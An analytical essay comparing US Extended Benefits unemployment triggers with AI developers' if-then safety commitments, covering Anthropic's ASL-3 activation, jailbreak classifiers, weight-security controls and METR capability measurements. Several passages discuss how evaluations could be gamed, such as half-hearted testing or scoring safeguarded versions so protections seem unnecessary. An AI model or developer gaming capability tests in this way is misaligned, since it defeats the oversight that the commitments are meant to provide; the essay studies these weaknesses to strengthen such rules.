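# What state-contingent unemployment policy teaches about if-then commitments for AI risk

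## How automatic benefit extensions and if-then commitments are built

A state-contingent policy sets out in advance what to measure, what reading triggers action, and what the action will be. ("State" here means the condition of the world, not one of the fifty states.) The United States has extended unemployment benefits this way since 1970. When unemployment in a state passes certain levels, people there who have used up their benefits can draw them for some weeks more. Since 2023, several artificial intelligence (AI) developers have made promises with the same structure, called if-then commitments. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must hold it back until specified safeguards are in place.

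The unemployment rules have been in use for more than fifty years, including several recessions, while the AI commitments are about three years old. The lessons we can draw from the unemployment rules for AI commitments depend first on how each works.

### Why benefits should last longer in a slump

Regular unemployment insurance in the United States is a joint federal-state programme based on the Social Security Act of 1935. Federal law sets the framework, and federal taxes pay for administration. Each state writes its own eligibility rules and pays benefits out of a payroll tax. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2020). Benefits replace only part of a worker's wage. The research service's earlier report, *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014), put the average payment in June 2014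 at $314 a week and found that 43% of recipients were using up their regular benefits five years after the 2007–2009 recession had ended.

A 26-week limit suits a labour market in which most people who look for work can find it within half a year. In a recession many cannot, however hard they look. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, a 2021 policy brief by Bell, Hedin and colleagues, cites research showing that households cut their spending and face a higher risk of poverty when benefits run out. Longer benefits also help steady the economy, which is the programme's other purpose. Unemployed people tend to spend what they receive, so payments that rise in a slump replace some of the demand that lost wages would have supported.

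However, longer benefits give some people a reason to look less hard for work or to turn down an offer. The Congressional Research Service describes this effect as relatively small and not a large contributor to high unemployment in recessions, but it is still a reason not to pay longer benefits in good years. Any fixed duration will therefore be too short in a slump or longer than necessary in a boom, and a duration that varies with the labour market avoids having to choose between the two.

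Congress can change how long unemployment benefits last by passing a law each time, and has often done so. Bell and colleagues call that process fickle, because benefits lapse when a vote comes late or when state agencies cannot reprogram old computer systems in time. In 1970 Congress tried to make extensions possible without a new vote by creating a permanent programme, Extended Benefits (EB).

### The Extended Benefits rules

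The *Employment Security Amendments of 1970* directed states to pay extended compensation to people who had exhausted their regular benefits. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Data and Materials on Unemployment Compensation* (1974), a state had to set up the new programme by 1 January 1972 to keep federal approval of its whole insurance system, and every state did so. Employers in a state without the programme would have lost a credit against their federal unemployment tax.

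Two measures of unemployment can trigger the programme. The insured unemployment rate (IUR) is the number of people claiming regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks, as a share of workers covered by the insurance. State agencies compute it weekly from their claims records, without seasonal adjustment. The total unemployment rate (TUR), the rate usually reported in the news, is the share of the labour force that is out of work and looking for a job. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates it monthly from survey data, and EB uses a seasonally adjusted three-month average. The IUR is usually lower because many unemployed people do not claim benefits, and it has other flaws as an indicator of recession.

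Most of the triggers also contain a lookback, which requires the current rate to exceed the state's rate in earlier years by a set ratio. The Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016), a final rule that updated the regulations, defines the triggers as follows.

| Trigger | Who uses it | Level | Lookback | Extra benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IUR with lookback | Every state | At least 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same 13-week period in the two previous years | Up to 13 weeks |
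| IUR alone | States that opt in | At least 6% | None | Up to 13 weeks |
| TUR | States that opt in | At least 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate for the same three months in either of the two previous years | Up to 13 weeks |
| TUR, high unemployment | The same states | At least 8% | The same 110% test | Up to 20 weeks in all |

A state opts in by changing its own law. Under the permanent arrangement, the federal government and the state each pay half the cost of EB, so a legislature that adds a trigger also commits the state's unemployment fund to half the cost of any extra benefits. Bell and colleagues report that by the spring of 2021, 37 states had the 6% option and about half had the TUR option. Only ten had the TUR option before the pandemic. Cost seems to explain much of the states' reluctance to add triggers. The Department of Labor attributes the heavy use of EB in 2007–2011 mainly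 to the many states that adopted the TUR trigger after the federal government temporarily took over the full cost.

The week counts are maximums. In a normal EB period, a person can receive the smallest of three amounts: 50% of their total regular entitlement, 13 times their weekly benefit, or 39 times their weekly benefit minus the regular benefits already paid. For someone with 26 weeks of regular benefits at $300 a week, all three come to $3,900, or 13 weeks of benefits. Someone whose shorter work history earned only 16 weeks of regular benefits gets half of that, or eight weeks. When the 8% trigger is on, the formula uses 80%, 20 and 46 instead of 50%, 13 and 39.

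Extra benefits start at the beginning of the third calendar week after the week in which the indicator meets the test. They stop at the end of the third week after the first week in which no trigger in the state's law is met. Once benefits turn on or off in a state, they must stay that way for at least 13 weeks, even if unemployment jumps while they are off. These minimum periods keep a state whose rate hovers around 5% from starting and stopping payments every few weeks.

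### What the lookback does

Suppose a state has only the mandatory trigger, and its IUR is 5.4%. In the same 13 weeks of the two previous years, the rate was 4.2% and 4.6%, which average 4.4%. Dividing 5.4 by 4.4 gives 1.227. The regulation drops everything after the second decimal place, which leaves 1.22, or 122%. Benefits turn on because both parts of the test are met: 5.4% is above 5%, and 122% is above 120%.

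A year later the IUR is 5.4% again. The rates for the two previous years are now 5.4% and 4.2%, which average 4.8%. The ratio is 1.125, which counts as 112%. Benefits turn off, even though the same share of insured workers is claiming as a year before. The rate would have had to reach 5.76% to keep them on.

If the rate was *b* two years ago and *r* both last year and now, the lookback requires *r* to be at least 1.2 times the average of *r* and *b*. That means *r* must be at least 1.5 times *b*, or 6.3% in the example. If the rate stays at *r* for one more year, it will be exactly 100% of the average for the previous two years, and the test will fail however high unemployment is. States with the 6% trigger partly avoid this problem because that trigger has no lookback, but a state stuck at 5.4% doesn't reach it.

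The Department of Labor explains that the lookback is meant to limit EB to states where unemployment is both high and rising, a sign that the labour market is getting worse. That aim is coherent, but it differs from the reason for longer benefits, which is that jobs are hard to find. For a person who has been out of work for seven months, a labour market that went bad last year and stayed bad offers no more jobs than one that is still deteriorating.

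The TUR lookback is easier to satisfy because it compares the current rate with each of the two previous years separately and passes if either ratio is high enough. If a state's TUR is 6.8%, up from 6.3% a year earlier and 6.0% the year before that, the ratios are 108% and 113%. The first is too low but the second is high enough, so the state meets the lookback. A state whose unemployment jumps and then stays flat can therefore keep extended benefits on for a second year, but not a third.

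The Department publishes these readings in regular notices, so anyone can check them. Trigger Notice No. 2020-47, effective 6 December 2020, listed Alaska with a TUR of 6.8%, equal to 110% of the rate a year earlier and 108% of the rate two years earlier. The first ratio barely met the test. Alaska's IUR of 6.88% also satisfied the mandatory trigger, so extended benefits there did not depend on the TUR ratio.

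In a closer case, the result can depend on how the Department shortens the ratio. Until 2011 it cut off the TUR ratio after two decimal places, as it still does for the IUR, so a ratio of 1.096 counted as 109% and failed. It then switched to rounding, which makes the same ratio 110%, and it passes. The Department argued that the TUR comes from a survey with sampling error, while the IUR comes from a full count of claims. In a simulation on data from 1993 to 2011, the change added an estimated $294 million in benefits. Neither the statute nor the regulations had specified which method to use.

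### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky described the corresponding idea for AI in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. He had worked on the idea since 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and he credits the name "if-then commitments" to another paper. He defines an if-then commitment as a developer's promise to have particular safeguards in place for any model that has a particular capability, and to hold up the model's development or release where necessary to keep that promise.

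His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is what he calls a tripwire capability, in this case the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. In footnotes, he adds that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10%. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights (the model's numerical parameters). A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model.

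Nobody can test for the tripwire directly, because the ideal experiment would have novices build real weapons. Developers instead use easier tasks, such as questions about laboratory biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not have reached it. Karnofsky therefore recommends leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near.

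If-then commitments were attractive partly for political reasons. People who expected dangerous models soon could sign the same commitment as people who never expected them, the first group because it would bring safeguards quickly and the second because it would require little more than testing. Legislators can similarly support a rule like EB without agreeing on when the next recession will come. Karnofsky also expected practical gains, because test designers would know from a stated tripwire what to look for, and companies would know from a stated safeguard what to build and roughly by when.

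Karnofsky acknowledged that if-then commitments work well for discrete catastrophes that someone can prevent but poorly for harms that build up through many small incidents, and that tests can never fully rule out a capability. He also thought voluntary promises would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, so regulation would have to follow. Until then, a developer might include an escape clause that lets it depart from the commitment if a rival without such limits is close to building a more capable model. He judged at the time that the best models were not close to his tripwire.

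Three companies had by then written if-then commitments into safety frameworks, which are published policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It barred the company from deploying a model that still scored above medium once safeguards were in place, and from further developing one that scored above high. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework listed "critical capability levels" that would trigger a response, but left the company to choose the safeguards case by case. In 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) cites laws in California and New York and the European Union's code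 of practice as now requiring developers to do so.

### The safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025

Anthropic reached the "if" of a commitment in its RSP and carried out the "then". The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Until May 2025, every Anthropic model ran under ASL-2, a baseline that included training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting the weights from opportunistic thieves.

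The version in force that month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. The baseline for comparison is what the same people could have achieved with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

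The procedure makes up for some of that vagueness. Anthropic must fully test a model when it shows the improvement that would come from at least four times as much effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have built up. The company must then make a case that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. The case must cover the main ways someone could misuse the model and include tests on versions without the safety training that might hide a capability. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case succeeds. If it does not, Anthropic must act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

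Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not determined that it had. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had made more modest gains, and Anthropic kept it under ASL-2.

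It is debatable how far the rule forced the decision. *Activating ASL3 Protections* presents the step as a precaution that the policy allowed. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established by then that they were necessary. Yet under the policy's default, a company that could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold had to upgrade. Most likely, the rule worked mainly by letting staff see the threshold coming and build the safeguards in time. Anthropic later wrote, similarly, that the policy had given it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards and that ASL-3 had proved feasible at reasonable cost.

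Anthropic added safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. To prevent misuse, it used classifiers, separate language models that check in real time what users type and what the model writes, and block a narrow class of harmful material. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's restrictions. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, though the threshold covers all four CBRN types. Anthropic also used slower monitoring of past traffic, rewarded people who reported jailbreaks, and had a procedure for retraining the classifiers within days or weeks of a new attack. To protect the weights, the company reported more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access. Another limits the rate at which data can leave the secure systems, so that a thief would need a long time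 to copy a large model and might be noticed.

This record needs two qualifications. Eight days before the release, Anthropic amended the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to cover "sophisticated insiders", people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. The company argued that the threats behind the threshold did not warrant that protection, but the change did make the standard easier to meet just before it applied. Second, the episode did not test whether Anthropic would accept a delay. If safeguards are not ready, the 2025 policy calls for temporary measures that give the same assurance and, failing those, for withdrawing the model or deleting its weights, with a pause in training any model of similar or greater ability until the security standard is met. Anthropic had its safeguards ready at release, so these more burdensome provisions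 did not come into play. The episode is good evidence that a developer will carry out a conditional promise it has prepared for and can keep without great sacrifice, but much weaker evidence about a promise that would delay the developer by months.

### The parts of a conditional rule

Automatic benefit extensions and if-then commitments have the same parts. Each needs an indicator, someone to measure it, and a threshold that triggers action. The rule must specify the response and provide for ending it once the condition has passed. It also needs an amendment procedure, because any rule written in advance will face unforeseen cases.

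| Part | Extended Benefits | ASL-3 rule for CBRN weapons, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | IUR, and TUR in states that opt in | Test results and expert judgement about help with weapons |
| Threshold | Fixed percentages, most with a lookback | "Significant" help to people with basic technical training; doubt counts as crossing |
| Measurer | State agencies for the IUR; Bureau of Labor Statistics for the TUR | Anthropic, with the final decision resting with two of its officers |
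| Response | Up to 13 or 20 more weeks of benefits | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft |
| Exit | Automatic when no trigger is met, after at least 13 weeks | Optional, if Anthropic concludes that the model is below the threshold |
| Amendment | Congress; state legislatures for the optional triggers | Anthropic's board, after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust |

The trust in the last row is an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic does not need its approval, so the company fills every role in the right-hand column itself.

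Roles are more spread out in EB, though not perfectly. A state's own agency computes its IUR, federal officials have to accept the agency's figures, and the state pays half the cost of the resulting benefits. EB's rules also change more slowly. The latest change in the official compilation of the *Federal-State Extended Unemployment Compensation Act of 1970* dates from January 2013, whereas Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the RSP between September 2023 and May 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026.

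The rules also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. EB stays off until the figures show that a state qualifies, and the first published TUR decides this even if the Bureau of Labor Statistics later revises it. The ASL-3 rule applies unless the developer can show that the model falls short of the capability threshold. Each default makes some sense. Delaying benefits by a few weeks harms the people waiting, but Congress can make up some of that harm later, whereas nobody can recall a weapon or stolen model weights.

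Three tests apply to any rule of this kind, and a rule can pass one and fail another. The first is whether its writers can specify a condition that tracks what they care about and that two honest people with the same evidence would judge the same way. EB does well on agreement, since a clerk with a calculator can apply it. It can do badly on tracking what its writers care about, as with the state that loses its benefits while its rate stays at 5.4%. The ASL-3 threshold is much closer to the actual worry but much harder to apply.

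Commitments also vary in credibility, meaning whether the people who rely on them have good reason to expect action when it is expensive. EB is backed by a statute and a shared source of money. The ASL-3 rule was backed mostly by Anthropic's word and reputation, and the policy contained an escape clause. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, while acknowledging the risk and pressing the US government to regulate.

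The last test is resistance to gaming and override. Gaming means changing the reading without changing the underlying condition, for instance by testing a model half-heartedly so that it seems less capable than it is. Override means that someone with authority sets the result aside. This can correct a rule that has misfired, as when a legislature pays benefits that a faulty trigger has withheld, but it can also make a rule ineffective just as it begins to bind. Whether overrides help or harm depends largely on who holds that power and whether they must give their reasons in public.

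## Choosing what to measure

Writing a conditional rule starts with choosing an indicator. Congress wanted EB to respond when jobs are hard to find, but no statistic measures that directly. The trigger that applies in every state instead uses the insured unemployment rate, which is quick to compute and free of sampling error. However, the number of people claiming regular benefits can fall for reasons unrelated to finding work.

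### Why the IUR is a poor guide to the labour market

The Congressional Research Service describes the IUR as an output of the unemployment insurance programme. The rate depends on how many people draw regular benefits, which in turn depends on each state's eligibility rules and how its agency handles claims. If a state raises the earnings a worker needs to qualify, fewer people draw benefits and the IUR falls, even if nobody has found a job. It also falls if fewer eligible people claim.

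The IUR may leave out most unemployed people. In 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service, an average of 26% of unemployed Americans received regular state benefits. If that share held in a state, and if both rates had the same denominator, total unemployment would have to reach about 19% before the IUR reached 5%. The required rate is lower in practice because the share rises in recessions, when laid-off workers with solid employment records make up more of the unemployed. Still, two states with equal unemployment can have very different IURs, and the one with stricter benefit rules will be slower to qualify for EB.

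The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, compared the state rates in December 2020 and found that states with low IURs that year had generally also had low IURs from 2007 to 2019. It attributed this partly to differences in industry and population, and partly to state policies that make benefits harder to get and keep. Some of that may be deliberate, but even a legislature that tightens eligibility only to save money makes EB less likely to turn on in the next recession, including for workers who still qualify.

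By 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service, the federal Advisory Council on Unemployment Compensation had found that changes in the workforce and states' funding problems had reduced the number of people receiving benefits. This had made the insured unemployment rate a less reliable guide to state economies, and Extended Benefits were less likely to be available during a recession. The council recommended a trigger based on the total unemployment rate, set at 6.5%, with no requirement that the rate be higher than in previous years.

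In the same year, at Congress's request, the Department of Labor published a comparison of the two indicators. In *Extended Benefit Triggers*, Corson and Rangarajan of the firm Mathematica examined how many of the people who exhaust regular benefits would have extended benefits available under each trigger. They found that the TUR triggers in recent legislation covered substantially more of these people than the IUR triggers in either EB or the temporary programme then running. They also found that a trigger with a lookback had to be set at a substantially lower rate to cover as many people as a trigger without one.

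During the pandemic, the choice of indicator still determined whether people in ten states could draw more benefits after running out of regular ones. On 29 November 2020, EB was off in 20 states. By The Hamilton Project's count, it would have been on in six of them (Arkansas, Colorado, Florida, Kentucky, Maine and Tennessee) if they had adopted the TUR option. In four other states, EB was on only because they had adopted that option.

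The TUR has faults besides sampling error and later revisions. It includes people who have never held an insured job, whom longer benefits wouldn't help. During the pandemic, it missed many workers on temporary layoff, as well as people who had stopped looking for work. Bell and colleagues found that the national IUR was at times higher than the national TUR, though it is usually lower. The main argument for the TUR is that it counts job seekers whether or not they draw benefits, so a state can't lower it by changing its benefit rules.

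### People on extended benefits leave the count

Under the original EB rules, people drawing extended benefits counted towards the IUR. Congress later excluded them from the count. The Congressional Research Service attributes this change to the Omnibus Reconciliation Act of 1980 in its main text, but to the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1981 in its summary table. Bell and colleagues also give 1980, but they place the change in the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981. The 1981 act is therefore more likely to be the source, and the similar names may explain the confusion.

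As a simplified example of what the exclusion can do, suppose a state has a million insured workers and only the mandatory trigger. In one week 80,000 of them lose their jobs. None of them finds work, and nobody else loses a job. All 80,000 draw regular benefits for 26 weeks, so the IUR settles at 8% and EB turns on. In week 27 they move to a temporary extension enacted by Congress, and the number of regular claimants drops to zero. The IUR is a 13-week average, so it falls gradually, reaching 4.9% in week 31. EB stops three weeks later, though all 80,000 are still out of work. If the temporary extension lasts 13 weeks, EB ends before any of them can use it.

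Real states have a steady flow of new claims, which slows the decline, but Minnesota followed a similar course in 2020. The Department of Labor announced on 3 May that EB would turn on there because the IUR had passed 5%. Claimants who used up their 26 weeks of regular benefits could first draw 13 weeks of Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation (PEUC), a temporary extension Congress enacted that spring, and then EB. The first wave of claimants left the count as they moved to these programmes. For the 13 weeks ending 28 November, the official IUR was 4.80%.

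On 13 December the Department announced that EB would turn off in Minnesota, and the last week of payments ended on 19 December. Bell and colleagues recalculated the rate with people on PEUC and EB included, and got 7.41%. That broader rate was rising. The official figure left out more than a third of the people claiming benefits, and it would have passed the 5% test if it had included them.

In the final week, 25,302 people in Minnesota claimed EB. The figure leaves out everyone who would have moved on to EB later if it had stayed on. The trigger ended EB payments at the wrong time, but Congress lengthened PEUC from 13 to 24 weeks on 27 December. The people who lost EB soon became legally eligible for benefits again, which reduced the harm for many of them.

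Bell and colleagues applied the same method to all 53 states and territories in the system. They took the official rates and the dates of EB periods from the Department of Labor's weekly notices. They then added the weeks claimed under PEUC and EB, and checked whether the higher rate would have kept EB on for longer. By 28 March 2021, EB had ended prematurely by this standard in 32 jurisdictions. The brief's headline, published on 20 April, gives 33. To estimate how many people this affected, they added up each jurisdiction's highest weekly number of EB claimants within a month of the date EB turned off, which gave a total of 314,841.

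Bell and colleagues call that total a lower bound, again because it omits people who would have reached EB later. But the total could still be too high. The Hamilton Project warns that the 2020 claims data overstated the number of people on benefits, because someone who received five weeks of back pay could appear as five claims. The worst overcounting was probably in a separate programme for the self-employed, which Bell and colleagues left out of their main calculation.

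The harm also varied between states. At their peak, EB claimants made up 29% of everyone on benefits in Alabama but only 6% in Maryland. In Alabama and Virginia, counting people on extensions would have delayed the end of EB only somewhat. In Maryland, Ohio and South Carolina, as in Minnesota, EB ended while the total number of claimants was not falling. Michigan narrowly failed on both indicators in March 2021. Its TUR was 6.4%, against a threshold of 6.5%, and its IUR was 4.5%, although 10.3% of its workers were claiming benefits, including those on extensions.

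The error is most likely late in a deep recession. Layoffs slow down, so few new claimants replace those who reach 26 weeks, but employers are still hiring too little for the long-term unemployed to find work. The IUR then falls as long-term unemployment rises, because people who move from regular benefits to EB no longer count toward the rate that keeps EB available. A similar divergence contributed to the end of EB in California in 2012.

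The extension is only part of the cause, because people who run out of regular benefits would leave the count even without it. But when they draw extended benefits, the state agency has a weekly record that they are still unemployed, and the formula excludes that record.

Bell and colleagues recommend that Congress put extension claimants back into the IUR. That would have kept EB on in Minnesota, but it would also create the opposite error, because an extension would raise the IUR by keeping people on the rolls who would otherwise have left. Of two states with identical labour markets, the one that already had EB could keep it while the other failed to qualify. That is arguably the better error in a slump. The TUR largely avoids both errors, although it may rise slightly if longer benefits lead some people to search less hard.

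### Biology tests that models now pass

The IUR gave a definite but wrong result in Minnesota, whereas tests of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon no longer give definite results.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the capability levels it had set in advance were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology, where its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But high scores don't show that the risk is high either, since someone who receives correct answers may still be unable to do the work. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

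A more direct approach is a wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive one and reports that the results remain ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. This delay makes slow trials better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out. If a trial found that a model gave novices substantial help, its more capable successors would probably do so too, and the finding would still be useful. But a finding that the model gave little help would provide almost no evidence about its successors.

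When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, its rule treated the model as if it had, so the ambiguity led to more safeguards. But the company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act, and it found that its own uncertainty made a weak case. A test that every new model passes also can't show when one reaches a second, more dangerous level.

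Anthropic cited this ambiguity as one reason for rewriting its policy, so it had some interest in stressing the problem. But METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has had similar difficulty measuring a different capability.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known indicator, the time horizon, measures what a model can do by how long the same work takes people. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The measure is easier to interpret than a test score, and a developer could in principle write a threshold in hours.

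In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its updated task set had relatively few tasks too hard for the latest generation of models. This shortage made estimates for the best models imprecise. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end of that range is close to the estimate for the older model. If a developer had promised stricter safeguards at 20 hours, this result could not have shown whether the promise applied.

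Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but paying skilled people to spend days on each one is expensive. Cotra notes that METR more often has to guess the human time for long tasks, and errors in those times carry over to the models' horizons. METR had treated the average time of successful human attempts as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of ten hours could be anything from about four to 23 hours.

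The estimated rate of improvement changed much less, with the doubling time for horizons shifting by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that affects all models equally shifts the whole curve without altering its slope. A bias that grows with task difficulty would alter the slope, for instance if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and the reanalysis could not test for that. A reliable slope may be enough for forecasting, but a trigger usually depends on the level, which is less reliable.

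Equal changes in the horizon may not represent equal changes in capability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that planned its safeguards by assuming the second increase would be as fast as the first could expect the next threshold too early.

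In METR's larger update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from tests of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities are still growing exponentially. It gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months, while Cotra put the long-run pace from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. Over a one-year study, horizons would grow almost fourfold at the slower pace and eightfold at the faster one.

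Results on the open-ended tasks were less impressive. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, finding none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports, though, that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

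The difference between the two kinds of task makes it harder to choose an indicator. Evaluators like tasks that a computer can score, because scoring them is cheap and leaves little room for dispute. Developers like them too, because reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) works best where a computer can check the answer. Scores on these tasks are therefore likely to rise sooner than performance on work that can't be checked automatically, such as choosing a research direction. In November, OpenAI reported a gap of this sort, with its models doing worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original set.

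Open-ended tasks measure something closer to what people want to know, but two honest graders may disagree about the result. They also take time that evaluators often don't have. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of an AI research competition, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. A developer that wants an outside evaluation to settle whether a threshold applies would have to arrange a more extensive one.

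### Whether safeguards can change the reading

EB's indicator fell partly because people had moved to the benefits that depended on it. A safeguard could affect an AI indicator in a similar way, though this is an inference from how the rules and tests work, not a documented case.

Suppose an unrestricted model completes 60% of a set of tasks related to weapons, and the developer's threshold is 50%. The developer adds classifiers that block most dangerous answers. If it then runs the same tests on the product that customers use, the score might be 10%. Someone comparing that score with the threshold could conclude that the model no longer needs the classifiers, although they are the only reason the score is low. The model's underlying ability would be unchanged, and anyone who stole the weights would have all of it.

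Anthropic's policy of May 2025 guards against this by requiring tests on versions without such safety training. Testing the protected version is still useful for finding out whether the safeguards work, and OpenAI's early framework used scores from protected versions to decide whether the company could deploy a model. It would be a mistake to use such a score to decide whether the safeguards are necessary. An outside evaluator could do so without knowing it if the developer provided only the public version of a model.

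Indicators based on experience have the same weakness. If a trigger depended on the number of people caught misusing a model, effective safeguards would reduce that number and then seem unnecessary. But some interventions reduce the danger itself. If a developer removed hazardous biology from the training data and the resulting model really knew less, a lower score would be accurate, just as a fall in the IUR is accurate when a claimant finds a job.

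Widespread use of AI has already complicated one related measurement. METR has studied how much AI speeds up software developers by timing their work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any single task harder to interpret. Task times therefore show less about AI's effect as developers rely on it more, though the cause here is the capability rather than a safeguard.

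The problem with safeguards should be easier to avoid than the one with the IUR, because a model with safeguards remains available for testing, and the developer can usually test it with them removed. The commitment can therefore specify which version to test, and require a new test of the unrestricted model before anyone lifts a safeguard because of a low score.

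## Setting the levels at which the rule turns on and off

Once a rule has an indicator, its writers must decide how high a reading starts the response and how low a reading ends it. Congress has made three lasting changes to EB's levels since 1970. In 1976 and 1992 it helped more states qualify, and in 1981 it made qualifying harder, partly to save money.

### The thresholds from 1970 to 1992

*Public Law 91-373* (1970), which created EB, had both a national and a state trigger. EB turned on in every state if the seasonally adjusted national IUR was at least 4.5% in each of the three most recent months. It turned on in a single state if that state's IUR was at least 4% over 13 weeks and passed the same 120% lookback used today.

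The lookback caused difficulties almost immediately. Between October 1972 and October 1976, Congress passed seven laws to relax it. The first six suspended the 120% test for limited periods, and the last permanently let states drop it whenever their IUR reached 5%. One of the temporary laws also lowered the national threshold to 4% for 1975 and 1976. That may be why the text of *Trend and Cycle Analysis of Unemployment Insurance and the Employment Service* (Vroman and Woodbury, 2004) gives 4% as the original national level. The statute set that level at 4.5%, which is also the figure in the paper's table.

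The Senate Finance Committee's *Unemployment Compensation Amendments* (1980) explained that states taking the 5% option could not choose 5.5% or 6% instead, and proposed letting states set any level from 5% upwards. According to a Department of Labor letter on the 1981 act, Congress then raised the thresholds for every state, the mandatory one from 4% to 5% and the optional one from 5% to 6%. The act also abolished the national trigger and stopped counting people on extended benefits in the insured unemployment rate. Vroman and Woodbury write that lawmakers believed extended benefits were discouraging too many people from working, and that the new Reagan administration wanted to cut domestic spending.

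The national trigger was expensive because it paid extended benefits even in states where jobs were fairly easy to find. But it also covered people in states whose IUR was low only because few of the unemployed drew benefits. After 1981, whether those people could get extended benefits depended only on their state's IUR.

In the early 1990s recession, the IUR turned EB on in so few states that in 1992 Congress added the TUR option, which states could use from March 1993. The permanent levels have not changed since.

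| Act | National trigger | State IUR with 120% lookback | State IUR alone (optional) | State TUR with 110% lookback (optional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4.5% | 4% | None | None |
| 1976 | 4.5% | 4% | 5% | None |
| 1981 | None | 5% | 6% | None |
| 1992 | None | 5% | 6% | 6.5%, or 8% for up to 20 weeks |

### How rarely EB turned on

The Department of Labor counted how often EB was on during periods of high unemployment, treating each state in each month as one case. From July 1991 to December 1994, it was on in 111 of 2,226 cases, or 5%. From March 2001 to December 2004, it was on in 38 of 2,438, less than 2%. EB did not turn on in California, New York or Pennsylvania during their severe recessions in the early 1990s. The share of cases with EB on rose to 44% for 2007–2011, as most states adopted the TUR option.

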